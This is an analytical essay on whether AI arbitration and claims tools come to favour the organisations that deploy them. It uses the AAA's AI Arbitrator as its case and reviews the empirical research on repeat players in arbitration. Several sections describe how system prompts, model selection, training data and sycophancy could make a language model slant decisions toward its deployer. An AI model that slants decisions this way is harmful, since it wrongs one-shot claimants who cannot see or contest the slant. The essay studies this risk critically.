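# Whether AI decision aids drift toward the interests of the customers who deploy them

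## What a decision aid is, who pays for it, and what would count as drift

A decision aid is software that drafts, scores or recommends the outcome of a dispute or claim, whether or not a person signs the result. Companies, insurers and arbitration bodies now use AI models for this work. The organisation that chooses and pays for the software is often one of the two sides in the dispute, or an institution that depends on one side's business. This raises the worry that the software's decisions will come to favour whoever pays.

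The AI Arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association (AAA) is a convenient first example because its rules are public. In arbitration, two parties agree that someone other than a court will decide their dispute, often through a clause in a contract they signed long before the dispute arose. The decision, called an award, is binding, and courts enforce it and overturn it only on narrow grounds. The AAA, a non-profit founded in 1926, supplies the rules, the administration and a roster of arbitrators. According to its home page, *The World’s Leading Provider of Dispute Solutions*, 580,000 cases were filed in 2025.

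### How the AI Arbitrator handles a case

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened its AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025 to construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses, according to *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). By December 2026, the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page also listed commercial disputes. In July 2026, claims still had to be for money and the platform still offered no binding arbitration in California, according to the AAA's *Release Notes* for version 1.6.

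The procedure follows the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025). The claimant files online and pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fee and the human arbitrator's pay. If the respondent refuses to take part, the AAA refunds the money and, where the contract calls for AAA arbitration, moves the case to its ordinary process. If the respondent agrees, the claimant has ten business days to send in evidence and argument, the respondent has ten to answer, and the claimant has ten more to reply. The software summarises the claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties check that the summaries are accurate. It then summarises the whole case, with a timeline and the key issues, and both sides may comment on this summary. The software also picks the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster.

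The software then analyses the key issues, the arbitrator comments on the analysis, and the software drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve the draft, edit it or rewrite any part of it, and normally has to finish within five business days of the parties' comments. The American Arbitration Association shows the parties only the final award, not the analysis or the draft, so the loser can't tell whether the arbitrator changed the draft.

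The American Arbitration Association (AAA) stresses that a human decides every case. Its rules nonetheless call the software's output a "preliminary decision", and *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, an AAA interview with its technology chief Diana Didia, describes a tool that summarises and also proposes outcomes for arbitrators to validate. How much the arbitrator's signature protects the parties therefore depends on how carefully the arbitrator checks the draft. *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) raises the problem of automation bias, the tendency of people who review a machine's recommendation to accept it even when it is wrong. That finding is about people using software in general, and nobody has shown it for arbitrators using this tool. The July release did, however, fix a fault in the review step that had let arbitrators go on to the award amounts before giving the required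 feedback on the key issues.

Outsiders have little evidence to work with. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* covers a Canadian decision that set aside an award for overreliance on AI, and raises the question of how anyone would detect such reliance without a glaring error like an invented citation. The law firm Travers Smith has said that parties would be interested to know, in each case, whether human review confirmed or overturned the AI. For some months there was also no track record to examine. Another law firm, Quinn Emanuel (2026), reported that the tool had not issued its first award as of March 2026.

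### The model, the deployer and the parties

The drafting is done by a language model, a program that has learned to predict what comes next from a very large body of text and can therefore answer questions and write documents. An organisation can shape an existing model cheaply with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every case and that the other party does not normally see. The instructions might specify which rules to apply or how to treat a missing invoice. A more expensive method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples or feedback. Fine-tuning alters the model's weights, the millions or billions of internal numbers that determine its output, and nobody can find out what has changed just by reading them.

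The American Arbitration Association (AAA) said in September 2025, in *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), that its AI arbitrator was trained on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined with examples labelled by experts. It also mentioned a "structured legal prompt library" and named QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, as its development partner. The AAA's fact sheet, *AI Arbitrator* (2025), advertises the awards as a source of real arbitrator logic, "not generic legal text".

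"Trained" could refer to more than one method here. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports fine-tuning on the expert-labelled examples. Didia's interview mentions engineered prompts and retrieval, in which software looks up relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. An auditor checking the tool for bias would want to know which of these methods used the 1,500 awards, since prompts and lists of retrieved awards can be read. The launch announcements also leave out which awards the AAA chose, and how often contractors, owners or frequent customers had won them. If the AAA chose badly, the losing party has little recourse. Best Lawyers, a legal directory, observes that the narrow grounds for overturning an award seem ill-suited to challenging the model itself.

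A decision aid's vendor is the organisation that builds or sells it, and its deployer is the organisation that selects, configures and pays for it. The AAA is the deployer of the AI Arbitrator and, with QuantumBlack, its vendor. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction, and Akin Gump notes that most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which can include arbitration tools, fall on the provider. A repeat player is a party, usually a company, that appears in many disputes of the same kind. A one-shot party, usually a consumer, patient or employee, expects to appear once.

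When an insurer runs its own claims software, the deployer is the repeat player. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has a less direct interest. It is not a party to the disputes, but companies name it in their contracts and could name a competitor instead. The AAA's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution* reports that Frank Rossi, its chief operations and revenue officer, had reservations about the AI Arbitrator that eased partly because long-standing customers showed strong interest. The AAA's *Faster. Better. Smarter* describes large corporate users as wanting tighter timelines and predictable costs, while smaller companies and people without lawyers make up nearly 40% of commercial and construction cases. These remarks show that the AAA pays attention to what its regular customers want, as any such body would, but they don't show that those customers want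 biased awards.

The pressure on this tool is probably weak for now, because both sides must agree to use it and neither can configure it. But it can already be used in disputes involving some one-shot parties. Since July 2026, the intake form has recorded whether a claimant or respondent is a homeowner. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reported that the AAA also expects the tool to expand eventually into consumer and employment law. In those cases, a company that arbitrates hundreds of times may face someone who will do it only once.

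### Tilt, drift and what they are easily confused with

Tilt is the gap between a tool's decisions and those it would make if it had no information about the deployer's interest and did not serve it. Drift is a tilt toward the deployer that arises or grows over time with no change in the law, the evidence or the mix of cases. For an institution like the AAA, the deployer's interest includes keeping the customers who bring it cases, so a tilt toward those customers counts as a tilt toward the deployer. Neither definition requires that anyone intended the result.

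The definitions can be written as a small calculation. Take a fixed set of cases in which one-shot parties claim money from the deployer or its customers. Let A(t) be the average award that the tool makes at time t, and N(t) the average that it would make with the deployer's interest taken out. Then

tilt(t) = N(t) − A(t)

and drift between two dates is the rise in tilt from the earlier to the later. Suppose N stays at $10,000. A tool that awards $9,600 on average in January and $9,100 in December, on the same files and under the same law, had a tilt of $400 and has drifted by $500. A tool that awards $9,600 from its first day to its last has a tilt and no drift.

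Nobody observes N, but a party-swap test can reveal part of it by running the same case twice with only the parties' labels or the user's side swapped. A replay test runs a fixed set of past cases through two versions or configurations of a tool and compares the decisions. It shows how far A has moved, but an upgrade that only corrects mistakes will also move A.

An error that hurts only one side is tilt only if the deployer's interest had something to do with it. For example, the AAA's July release notes list a known fault in which a case page may wrongly indicate that the claimant filed no position statement. This can only hurt claimants, and the AAA asks users who encounter it to get in touch. The fault could be tilt if, for instance, a company that was always the respondent knew about it and didn't fix it.

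A strict burden of proof is harder to classify because it matters where the rule came from. If the law requires claimants to document every item of loss, people with poor records will lose, and where most claimants are homeowners and most respondents are builders, the totals will favor builders. A tool that applies the same requirement to a builder suing a homeowner is even-handed, so a low win rate for homeowners is weak evidence of tilt by itself. But if the deployer wrote the strict requirement into the system prompt because it is nearly always the respondent, the tool decides differently from how it would without the deployer's interest, which is tilt by the definition above. A test that only swapped the parties' names would miss this, because the rule doesn't mention names.

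Some software openly works for one side, as a lawyer does. *The AAA AI Arbitrator* distinguishes the American Arbitration Association's two-party AI Arbitrator from one such tool, its Resolution Simulator, which gives a single party a simulated, non-binding decision for planning and settlement. A partisan tool is unobjectionable as long as nobody mistakes its output for a neutral finding. It becomes a problem when software configured for one side produces what the other side receives as a decision, and an insurer's claims software can come close to doing this.

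The simulator uses the same AI reasoning as the AI Arbitrator, according to the law firm Dechert. A company with many disputes could in principle rehearse on it and learn which arguments work before facing an opponent. That would help repeat players without any bias in the tool, which would respond the same way to anyone who had practised as much.

### Four routes by which a tool could come to favour its deployer

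The deployer's choice of model could produce a tilt without any bad faith. Suppose an insurer tries ten equally accurate models on last year's claims, finds that their total payouts differ by a few percent, mostly by chance, and buys the one with the lowest total. The insurer has then selected a model for favouring insurers, even though nobody built it to do so. If the insurer repeats this at every upgrade, the result may well be drift. The AAA, by contrast, says it benchmarks draft awards against expert human judgment, and Didia's interview stresses that systems need revalidation when the underlying models change. This is a real safeguard if the benchmark is itself neutral. The closest evidence on choice concerns human decision-makers, and consists of arbitration records on the repeat-player effect, the finding that parties who arbitrate often do better than those who arbitrate once, and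 economic models of "slant", meaning how far a decision-maker departs from the award he or she believes fair in order to be chosen.

Instructions are the most direct route. A system prompt can favour the deployer openly or through a neutral-sounding rule like the one about paperwork. Just mentioning whom the model is working for might be enough, because language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to side with the user or the user's stated view regardless of its merits. Experiments in which language models are told whose side they are on are relevant here, and so, by analogy, are experiments on human experts and auditors paid by one side.

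*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) warns that companies may steer AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping, toward the interests of developers and deployers over those of users, and that no rule makes them disclose the conflict. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that whoever controls an assistant owes its users duties of loyalty and care like those of a trustee. Both works concern assistants, where the person at risk is the user. In a dispute, the person at risk may not be a user. For example, a patient whose insurer uses software to score a claim never chose that software and can't switch to another.

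Gorer argues that if earlier awards consistently favoured certain contract clauses or industry practices, a model trained on them may do the same in its drafts. This is a conjecture about the AI Arbitrator. The pattern would amount to tilt only if it reflected the deployer's interest, for instance because frequent customers had kept choosing the arbitrators who wrote those awards.

Later feedback also matters. Since July 2026, users of the AAA's platform have been able to give its AI Assistant's answers a thumbs up or down, and the AAA uses these ratings to improve the answers. The ratings apply to the assistant and not to draft awards, but wherever customers rate a tool, a firm with two hundred cases can submit far more ratings than a homeowner with one. Experiments on fine-tuning and customer feedback in language models are the relevant evidence here.

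The last route is control of the case file. A model can weigh only the material it is given, and an insurer's staff may decide which medical reports to include. The AAA's design prevents much of this, since both sides file their own material and check the summaries, and the rules bar the software and the arbitrator from considering anything else. For other tools, the evidence has to come from records of actual use in claims software and medical review, and from replays of past consumer disputes. Audits on controlled cases can miss the problem completely because the auditor gives the tool a complete file.

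### The case for such tools

Broyde and Mei (2024), in *Don't Kill the Baby! The Case for AI in Arbitration*, argue that the Federal Arbitration Act, the US statute that makes courts enforce arbitration agreements, lets parties agree by contract to have an AI decide their dispute. In their view, arbitration exists so that people can set their own standard of fairness, and third parties should not forbid an informed choice because a machine lacks empathy or might discriminate. They also argue that AI costs less, works faster and decides more consistently, and that many of the biases its critics fear originate with humans. They call for empirical comparison of AI and human arbitration.

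I find no fault with the consent argument where two construction firms opt in after a dispute has begun.

The argument from consent is weaker where a company writes the choice into a standard contract. Quinn Emanuel notes that parties can agree to use the AAA's tool before or after a dispute arises, and a consumer who ticks a box may not be the informed adult Broyde and Mei have in mind.

The savings are plausible, but the evidence for the exact figures is weak. The AAA advertises decisions 20–25% faster and costs 35–45% lower. Its 2025 fact sheet gave nearly the same numbers months before the tool had issued an award, and attributed them to "early testing". Akin Gump reports that the AAA projects 30 to 45 days for a typical small case that would otherwise take 60 to 75. That would cut the time by 40–50%, about twice the advertised reduction. Even the smaller saving would matter to a small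 contractor whose claim now costs more to pursue than it is worth.

Didia's interview contrasts human fatigue, bias and time pressure with software that reads every line. If a tool treats like cases alike, the outcome no longer depends on whether the parties draw a harsh or tired arbitrator. But if the tool favors one side, it will do so in every case, whereas the leanings of many separate arbitrators may partly cancel out. Consistency also makes the tool much easier to test than several thousand arbitrators, since an auditor can give it the same case twice.

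Software also has no personal income at stake, whereas a human arbitrator who hopes for another appointment has a reason to please the party likely to offer it. The people who choose and configure the model may have a similar reason, because a vendor wants its contract renewed and an arbitration body wants companies to keep naming it in their contracts. How worrying this is depends partly on how strongly the same incentive has affected human arbitrators, whose awards from past decades can be examined.

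## Do companies that arbitrate often win more? The case records

In most of the available case records, companies with many arbitrations win more than companies with only one. It is much less clear whether arbitrators' interest in future work contributes to this. The records all concern human arbitrators, not AI ones.

### Where the idea comes from

The legal scholar Marc Galanter distinguished repeat players from one-shot parties among users of the courts in his 1974 paper *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*. His ideal repeat player litigates often, has little at stake in any single case, and has the resources to pursue its long-run interests.

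Galanter argued that a repeat player has several advantages. It writes the contract, and it has specialists on hand, so each new case costs it little. It can build a reputation for not giving in, and it can risk a heavy loss in one case to do better on average over many. It can also lobby for better rules, settle cases likely to set an unfavorable precedent and fight those likely to set a favorable one. These advantages would help even before a perfectly neutral judge. Another advantage he lists, familiarity with officials, is the only one that comes close to bias. He quotes an observer of debt cases who said the court clerk seemed more receptive to the creditors' representatives, whom he knew, than to debtors he had never met.

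Galanter called his essay speculative. *A Classic at 25* (1999), a commentary published 25 years later, objected that nobody had yet shown repeat playing to be important in litigation. Arbitration changes the repeat player's advantages somewhat. Awards set no precedent, so there is less to gain from picking which cases to fight. But hearings are private, so a company that has kept its old awards knows things about arbitrators that its opponent can't look up. The parties also pay arbitrators by the case and often have a say in choosing them, which raises the worry that arbitrators may favor companies that could appoint them again.

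### What the records show

The phrase "repeat-player effect" covers two comparisons. The first compares companies that arbitrate often with companies that arbitrate once. The second compares cases where the company and the arbitrator have met in more than one case, which researchers call repeat pairs, with cases where they haven't. If arbitrators favor companies to get more work, companies should do better in repeat pairs than in other cases, whereas having good lawyers should help a company in front of any arbitrator.

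In *Employment Arbitration* (1997), published under the name Bingham, Amsler examined 270 awards from 1993 and 1994 and counted an employer as a repeat player if it appeared more than once in the sample. Employees won 71% of cases against one-shot employers and 16% against repeat players. Winning employees recovered 48% of their claim from one-shot employers and 11% from repeat players.

These gaps are so large that the arbitrators are unlikely to explain them fully. Colvin points out in *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (2011) that early samples mixed cases under employers' standard procedures with cases under individually negotiated contracts. The negotiated contracts often belonged to senior executives, who tend to win more. If the executives mostly faced companies that appeared only once, part of the gap comes from the executives' stronger claims.

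Amsler's follow-up study of 203 employment cases also looked at repeat pairs. *After the Revolution* (Horton and Chandrasekher 2015), a review of this literature, reports that employees won 5 of 20 cases (25%) when the employer had used the arbitrator before and 86 of 155 (55%) otherwise. But the 155 include one-shot employers, which by definition can't be in a repeat pair. Employees won 23% of their cases against repeat players overall, so repeat players did about equally well whether or not they had used the arbitrator before, though 20 cases are too few to settle the matter.

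Researchers could study larger samples after 2003, when California began requiring arbitration bodies to publish basic facts about their consumer and employment cases. The AAA publishes these facts for cases nationwide. The disclosures include the company, the arbitrator and the award, but not the legal claim or the evidence.

Colvin used these records to study 1,213 employment awards from 2003 to 2007, all under procedures written by employers. He counted any award of money as an employee win and any employer with more than one case in the data as a repeat player. Employees won 31.6% of cases against one-shot employers and 16.9% against repeat players. The average award, counting losses as zero, was $40,546 against one-shot employers and $16,134 against repeat players.

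Colvin also compared repeat players only with each other, which removes the problem in Amsler's comparison. Employees won 18.6% of cases when the employer and arbitrator were not a repeat pair and 12.0% when they were. Critics had argued that a pair's first case together shouldn't count, since an arbitrator can only return a favour in a later one. With first cases left out, the win rates were 17.9% and 11.4%, a similar gap but with weaker statistical support.

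He then estimated both effects together in a regression that controlled for the year and for whether the employee had a lawyer, but not for the size or type of claim. Facing a repeat player multiplied the employee's odds of winning by 0.514, and a repeat pair multiplied them by a further 0.598. Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a 49% fall in the odds is a smaller fall in the chance of winning, though he treats the two as the same. An employee with a 31.6% chance of winning against a one-shot employer would have about a 19% chance against a repeat player, and about 12% if the employer and arbitrator were also a repeat pair.

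The consumer records are less uniform. The Searle Civil Justice Institute, a research centre at Northwestern University, studied 240 AAA awards from 2007 in cases that consumers had brought. Consumers won 55% of cases against businesses that appeared only once and 52% against those that appeared more than once, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the institute instead defined repeat players as businesses that had already told the AAA where to send claims against them, consumers won 43% of cases against repeat players and 56% against other businesses.

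Horton and Chandrasekher had a much larger sample, 1,407 consumer awards from cases filed between July 2009 and December 2013. Consumers won 42% of the time against one-shot businesses and 31% of the time against repeat players. When they applied Colvin's regression to these cases, the difference between one-shot businesses and repeat players was no longer statistically significant, but the repeat-pair effect was significant.

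| Study | Awards | Claimant wins against one-shot company | Claimant wins against repeat player | Claimant wins, no repeat pair | Claimant wins, repeat pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amsler, employment | 270 | 71% | 16% | – | – |
| Amsler's follow-up, employment | 203 | 67% | 23% | 55% | 25% |
| Colvin, employment | 1,213 | 31.6% | 16.9% | 23.4% | 12.0% |
| Searle Institute, consumer | 240 | 55% | 52% | – | – |
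| Horton and Chandrasekher, consumer | 1,407 | 42% | 31% | 38% | 23% |

Horton and Chandrasekher then dropped the yes-or-no definition of a repeat player, since a company with two cases has little in common with one that has five hundred. They sorted companies into tiers by number of cases and controlled for claim size, hearing type, case length and the experience of the consumer's lawyer. Companies with 2 to 127 cases did no better than one-shot companies. Consumers' odds of winning against companies with 128 to 276 cases were about a fifth of their odds against one-shot companies, and above 276 cases they were about a sixteenth. If a consumer had a 42% chance of winning against a one-shot company, the chance would fall to about 13% in the first of these tiers and 4% in the second. The top-tier figure is based on very few companies, and the analysis of award sizes includes only three consumer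 wins in that tier.

With the tiers in place, the repeat-pair effect disappeared. Disputing's *Employment Arbitration After the Revolution*, a blog summary of a 2016 article by the same two authors, reports the same result for employment cases. Employees did worse against the most frequent employers, but repeat pairs made no difference. Colvin and Gough (2015), in *Individual Employment Rights Arbitration in the United States*, did find a repeat-pair effect in 2,802 employment awards. They used a simple count of each employer's cases, which assumes that each extra case matters equally.

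The studies probably disagree because they use different measures of how often a company arbitrates. A company with five hundred cases will get the same arbitrator again far more often than a company with three. If a regression codes both as "repeat players", some of the big company's general advantage will look like an effect of meeting the same arbitrator again. The advantage of companies that arbitrate very often is therefore well established, at least at the AAA, but the extra advantage of returning to the same arbitrator is doubtful.

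### Why frequent arbitrators might win more

Colvin lists six possible reasons. Larger employers can afford better lawyers. They may learn how arbitration works by doing it repeatedly. They may treat employees more fairly, so that the claims against them are weaker. They may have internal grievance procedures that resolve the good claims early. Arbitrators may favour them in the hope of future work. Or they may get better at identifying arbitrators who already lean their way, which doesn't require any arbitrator to change their views. Only the last two would give an employer an added advantage when it appears before the same arbitrator again.

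Early settlement can produce a large gap in win rates by itself. Suppose two companies each face 100 claims, half of them strong and half weak, and a neutral arbitrator upholds 80% of strong claims and 10% of weak ones. The company that arbitrates everything loses 45 of its 100 cases. The other company settles 40 of the strong claims and arbitrates the remaining 60, of which it loses 13, or 22%. Its loss rate is about half the first company's, though the arbitrator treated every claim the same way and the 40 people who settled may be satisfied.

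There is some evidence that this happens. In the Searle data, businesses that had registered an address with the AAA resolved 71% of their cases before an award, compared with 55% for other businesses. Elizabeth Hill, who studied 200 employment awards from 1999 and 2000, described an "appellate effect" in which a company's in-house programme resolves the claims with merit and the arbitrator hears the rest. But Hill didn't compare win rates for repeat and one-shot employers, so she was explaining other people's data.

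Win rates also depend on the type of dispute. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that consumers who went to arbitration to contest a debt won 7 of 66 cases, while those with other complaints about financial companies won 25 of 92. A lender that faces mostly debt disputes would therefore have a good record before any arbitrator. In an extreme case of weak claims, Horton and Chandrasekher found that consumers whose lawyers arbitrated most often did far worse than consumers with no lawyer. They later traced this to a single outfit, World Law Group, that had filed numerous baseless cases.

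The figures could also hide an effect. Colvin notes that experienced lawyers for employees may agree with the employer to reuse arbitrators whom both sides trust. Employees would do relatively well in those repeat pairs, which would raise the average, so they could do worse in the remaining repeat pairs than the figures suggest.

### Experience or the company itself?

In *Empirically Investigating the Source of the Repeat Player Effect in Consumer Arbitration* (2019), Chandrasekher and Horton tried to narrow down the possible explanations. The paper is a draft marked "preliminary and incomplete" and seems not to have been published since, so its results deserve less weight than those of the earlier articles. It compares an "experience" explanation, in which companies win because they have arbitrated before, with a "defendant-specific" one, in which they win because of their own characteristics,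 such as being large and well represented.

The data cover 14,691 consumer disputes at the AAA from 2010 to 2016, of which 4,570 ended in an award. A small number of companies account for many of the disputes. Of 5,034 companies, 866 appeared more than once, and half of those appeared exactly twice. Fourteen companies appeared more than 100 times and were involved in 37% of the cases, including AT&T with 1,533.

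To separate the two explanations, the authors gave every case a number *n*, the company's running count of appearances up to that point. In simplified form, their regression is

P(consumer wins) = *a* + *b* × (company's tier) + *c* × *n* + *d* × *n*² + controls

If experience helps, a company should do better in its fiftieth case than in its fifth, and *c* should be negative. If the company's own characteristics help instead, *b* should be negative for the top tier and *c* should be close to zero.

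Without the tiers, each additional appearance lowered the consumer's chance of winning by about 0.14 percentage points. The effect shrank as appearances accumulated, but it still added up to several points over fifty cases. With the tiers included, the effect of an extra appearance disappeared, while facing one of the fourteen most frequent companies still lowered the consumer's chance by 21 percentage points. Another regression included a separate constant term for each company, known as a fixed effect, so that it compared AT&T's later cases, for example, only with AT&T's earlier ones. It also showed no gain from experience.

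Chandrasekher and Horton conclude that the company matters more than its experience. They caution, however, that many of the companies had arbitrated for years before 2010 and may have already learned what there was to learn. They add that the companies' law firms may also have brought experience, which the data can't show because the disclosures leave out the companies' lawyers.

This result is decent evidence against the idea that companies learn to win by arbitrating, but weak evidence on whether arbitrators favour big customers. Although the draft treats arbitrators' hope of future work as part of the experience explanation, an arbitrator can know that AT&T is a valuable customer without seeing it go through hundreds of cases. If arbitrators favoured AT&T for that reason, they would have done so as much in 2010 as in 2016, and the regression would attribute the effect to AT&T's fixed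 characteristics, along with the effects of its size and lawyers.

The repeat-pair results are more relevant to bias. A repeat pair lowered the consumer's chance by 9 points in the simplest version of the model and by a statistically insignificant 3 points once the model included the tiers. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the AAA normally appoints the arbitrator in consumer cases unless the parties have agreed otherwise. An arbitrator who wanted more consumer work would need to stay on good terms with the AAA more than with any one company. Any pressure to please frequent customers would then affect all of an arbitrator's cases against them, not just those in repeat pairs.

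All of this evidence comes from the AAA, which has fairness rules that some competitors lack. Chandrasekher and Horton (2019), in *Arbitration Nation*, extended the analysis to 40,680 cases from four providers. Their later draft reports that the companies that arbitrated most often also had an advantage in injury cases at two of the other providers, JAMS and ADR Services.

### Arbitrators' backgrounds and the design of the forum

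Another way to look for bias is to compare arbitrators with different interests. *The Influence of Arbitrator Background and Representation on Arbitration Outcomes* (Choi, Fisch and Pritchard, 2014) does this with 417 awards from 1998 to 2000 in disputes between investors and their brokers, a type of arbitration that Egan, Matvos and Seru later studied on a larger scale. Each panel had two "public" arbitrators, who were supposed to lack substantial ties to the securities industry, and one industry arbitrator. The parties received lists of candidates with background information and could strike names. The paper measures the share of the claimed loss that the panel awarded, which averaged 38%.

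About a fifth of the public arbitrators had some connection to the industry. Across all cases, these ties made no significant difference to awards. But when the public arbitrator who wasn't chairing the panel had industry ties, investors without a lawyer received significantly less. Investors with a lawyer didn't, and the authors suggest this is because lawyers strike the worst candidates. Since 87% of investors had a lawyer, the result for those without one comes from a few dozen cases.

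Choi and colleagues also tested the future-work explanation more directly by looking at people who arbitrate for a living, who should care most about being chosen again. Awards were lower when the second public arbitrator was a professional, but not when the chair was, although the chair has more control over the case. It is hard to see why a financial motive would affect only the less powerful arbitrator. I consider this weak evidence that the incentive affects some arbitrators.

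The design of the forum also matters. For *The devil is in the details*, Talesh and Alter (2020) observed 57 hearings under the "lemon laws" of California and Vermont, which give similar rights to buyers of defective cars. In California, car manufacturers fund the forum, an outside organisation runs it, and a single arbitrator trained by that organisation decides the case. In Vermont, the state runs a five-member board with a technical expert, a car dealer and three citizens, who get little or no formal training. They conclude that the design of private arbitration and the training of its arbitrators bring business values into the process and give repeat players a way to gain an advantage.

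The two systems differ in so many ways that 57 hearings can't show how much of this is due to the training. For the training to have an effect, an arbitrator only has to apply what it taught. He or she doesn't have to think about the next appointment, or even know who pays for the forum.

### What win rates can show, and what carries over to software

A gap in win rates is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish bias. As the settlement example above shows, a gap can arise even when the arbitrator is neutral, and a biased forum can produce no gap. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that when both sides can predict the outcome, they settle the clear cases and fight only the close ones, so each side wins about half regardless of the rules. If everyone knows that a forum leans toward companies, claimants will accept smaller settlements or never file, and the harm will not appear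 in the awards. An audit of real outcomes therefore has to account for the mix of cases and for settlements.

Even if companies that arbitrate often were proven to have an advantage, it might not be specific to arbitration. The law professor Stephen Ware argues that frequent litigants may do just as well in court, in which case the arbitration figures mean little without court figures to compare them with. This is a fair objection to the claim that arbitration is worse than court, but it doesn't show that either is neutral.

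Several of the explanations would also apply to an unbiased AI arbitrator. A company with good lawyers will send it a better-organised file, and a company that settles its weak cases will send it only strong ones. A high win rate for repeat players would therefore be no more conclusive as evidence of bias in an AI arbitrator than it is in human ones.

A company's experience with arbitration could well matter more if software drafts the awards, though nobody has tested this. That experience is now spread over many arbitrators with different habits, which may be one reason Chandrasekher and Horton found no benefit from it. If one model drafts every award, what a company learns from one case is useful in the next, at least until the model changes.

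In California's lemon-law hearings, the organisation that runs the forum trains the arbitrators. The deployer of an AI decision aid does something similar when it writes a system prompt or picks examples for fine-tuning.

Colvin's last explanation, that employers with many arbitrations learn to pick favourable arbitrators, may be the one that applies most directly to companies like the insurer that tests ten models on last year's claims. An employer can't run the same kind of test on arbitrators. It has only a handful of past awards to go on, and it can't ask five candidates to decide the same case and then hire the one it likes best.

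## What happens when only one side can choose the decision-maker well

US brokerage firms reportedly keep private rankings of arbitrators and use them to decide whom to reject. Their customers can reject just as many arbitrators but usually know little about the candidates. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, measured how this difference in knowledge affects awards and built an economic model of how arbitrators respond to it. Their evidence is about human arbitrators, but much of the model's logic could apply to companies that sell AI decision aids.

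### What the brokerage disputes show

Nearly every US brokerage contract requires disputes to go to arbitration run by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers. Neither side can pick a different forum, which makes the data unusually clean. For each seat on a panel, a computer draws a random list of arbitrators from the local roster. From 2007 to 2017, the list had ten names and each party could strike up to four. Both parties rank the remaining names, and the arbitrator with the best combined ranking gets the seat. Arbitrators earn roughly $1,200 for a typical case and nothing for being on the roster.

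Egan and colleagues collected 4,699 disputes between customers and financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. Customers asked for $759,000 on average, with a median of $240,000, and the average award was 53% of the request. For 536 cases, they also had the full random lists of arbitrators, so they could compare those who got the case with those who didn't.

Two arbitrators never decide the same case separately, so the authors estimated how each one leans from awards in similar cases. Their regression controlled for the allegations, the financial product, the size of the claim, the adviser's record, the place and the year. Adding a separate term for each arbitrator raised the share of variation in awards that it explained from 19% to 55%. Much of that increase is due to chance, since many arbitrators decided only a few cases. When the authors shuffled arbitrators among cases at random, the regression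 still explained 37%. Even after they shrank their estimates to allow for this noise, an arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry than average awards 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, which is $33,600 on the median claim.

Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to be picked from a list than those who gave above-average awards. If both sides were equally good at striking names, a lean toward the industry wouldn't help an arbitrator get work. The 50% figure is for arbitrators with at least five awards and experience as a chair, whose leaning the researchers could measure best. In the full set of lists, the estimated effect is less than half as large and only marginally significant, but it has the same direction in every version of the estimate and in the wider data without lists.

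Comparing arbitrators on the same list removes much of the concern that industry-friendly arbitrators might get weaker claims, because everyone on a list is being considered for the same case. A 2007 rule change provides another check. It limited each party to striking four names per list, where previously they could strike as many as they liked. The firms' advantage in selection then fell by more than half.

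Knowledge seems to help customers too. Those who hired a lawyer specialising in investor arbitration got arbitrators whose awards were about 8 points higher than those of the arbitrators chosen when customers had no lawyer. Other lawyers made no measurable difference. The paper also reports modest evidence that experienced firms choose better than inexperienced ones, but the estimated gap is under two points and not statistically significant. This fits Chandrasekher and Horton's earlier finding that companies don't win more as they accumulate cases. A small brokerage firm may be able to get a good strike list from its lawyers.

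### Why every arbitrator has a reason to lean

In a hypothetical dispute, a firm and a customer each strike two names from a list of five arbitrators, who would award the customer 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of the claim. If both sides know these figures, the firm strikes the 60% and 70% arbitrators, the customer strikes the 30% and 40% ones, and the customer gets 50%. If only the firm knows them, it strikes the same two, while the customer strikes two at random. The case is then equally likely to go to the 30%, 40% or 50% arbitrator, and the average award is 40%.

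So far no arbitrator has done anything wrong, but the 60% arbitrator never gets work from this list. If she cuts her awards to 45%, she takes the place of the 50% arbitrator, who then has a reason to cut his awards too. If both sides were informed, arbitrators would have a reason to move toward the middle, because the 30% arbitrator would gain by awarding more and the 70% arbitrator by awarding less.

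Economists call arbitrators "statistically exchangeable" when the outcome doesn't depend on which of them hears the case. Ashenfelter and other economists argued in 1992 that letting the parties choose encourages this, because they eliminate anyone known to favour one side. The argument works well for unions and employers, who both know the arbitrators. Egan and colleagues show that exchangeability fails as a test of fairness when only one side knows them. If arbitrators cared only about money, they would compete for cases by lowering their awards until all of them gave the lowest possible award. They would then be exchangeable but as biased as they could be. Likewise, agreement among several AI tools is weak evidence that any of them is neutral.

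Most arbitrators presumably dislike giving awards they think unfair, and the model includes this. Let *b* be the share of the claim that an arbitrator believes fair and *a* the share she actually awards, so that her slant is *b* − *a*. When she slants toward the firm, her expected payoff is

U = q(a) × [fee − θ × (b − a)]

where q(a) is her chance of getting the case and θ measures, in dollars, how much she minds departing from her belief. When only firms are informed, q falls as *a* rises. The slant that gives her the highest payoff is

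b − a = fee/θ − q(a)/|q′(a)|

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. The first term is the slant at which her discomfort would cancel out the entire fee. The second term is large when a slightly lower award would hardly improve her chance of selection, in which case she has little reason to slant.

The authors set the fee at $1,200 and chose θ to make the model reproduce the roughly five-point rise in awards that followed the 2007 rule change. The resulting θ implies that an arbitrator will take one percentage point off an award for an extra $100 of income. The first term is therefore 12 points, which is the most that any arbitrator in the model would slant an award.

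### How much consumers lose

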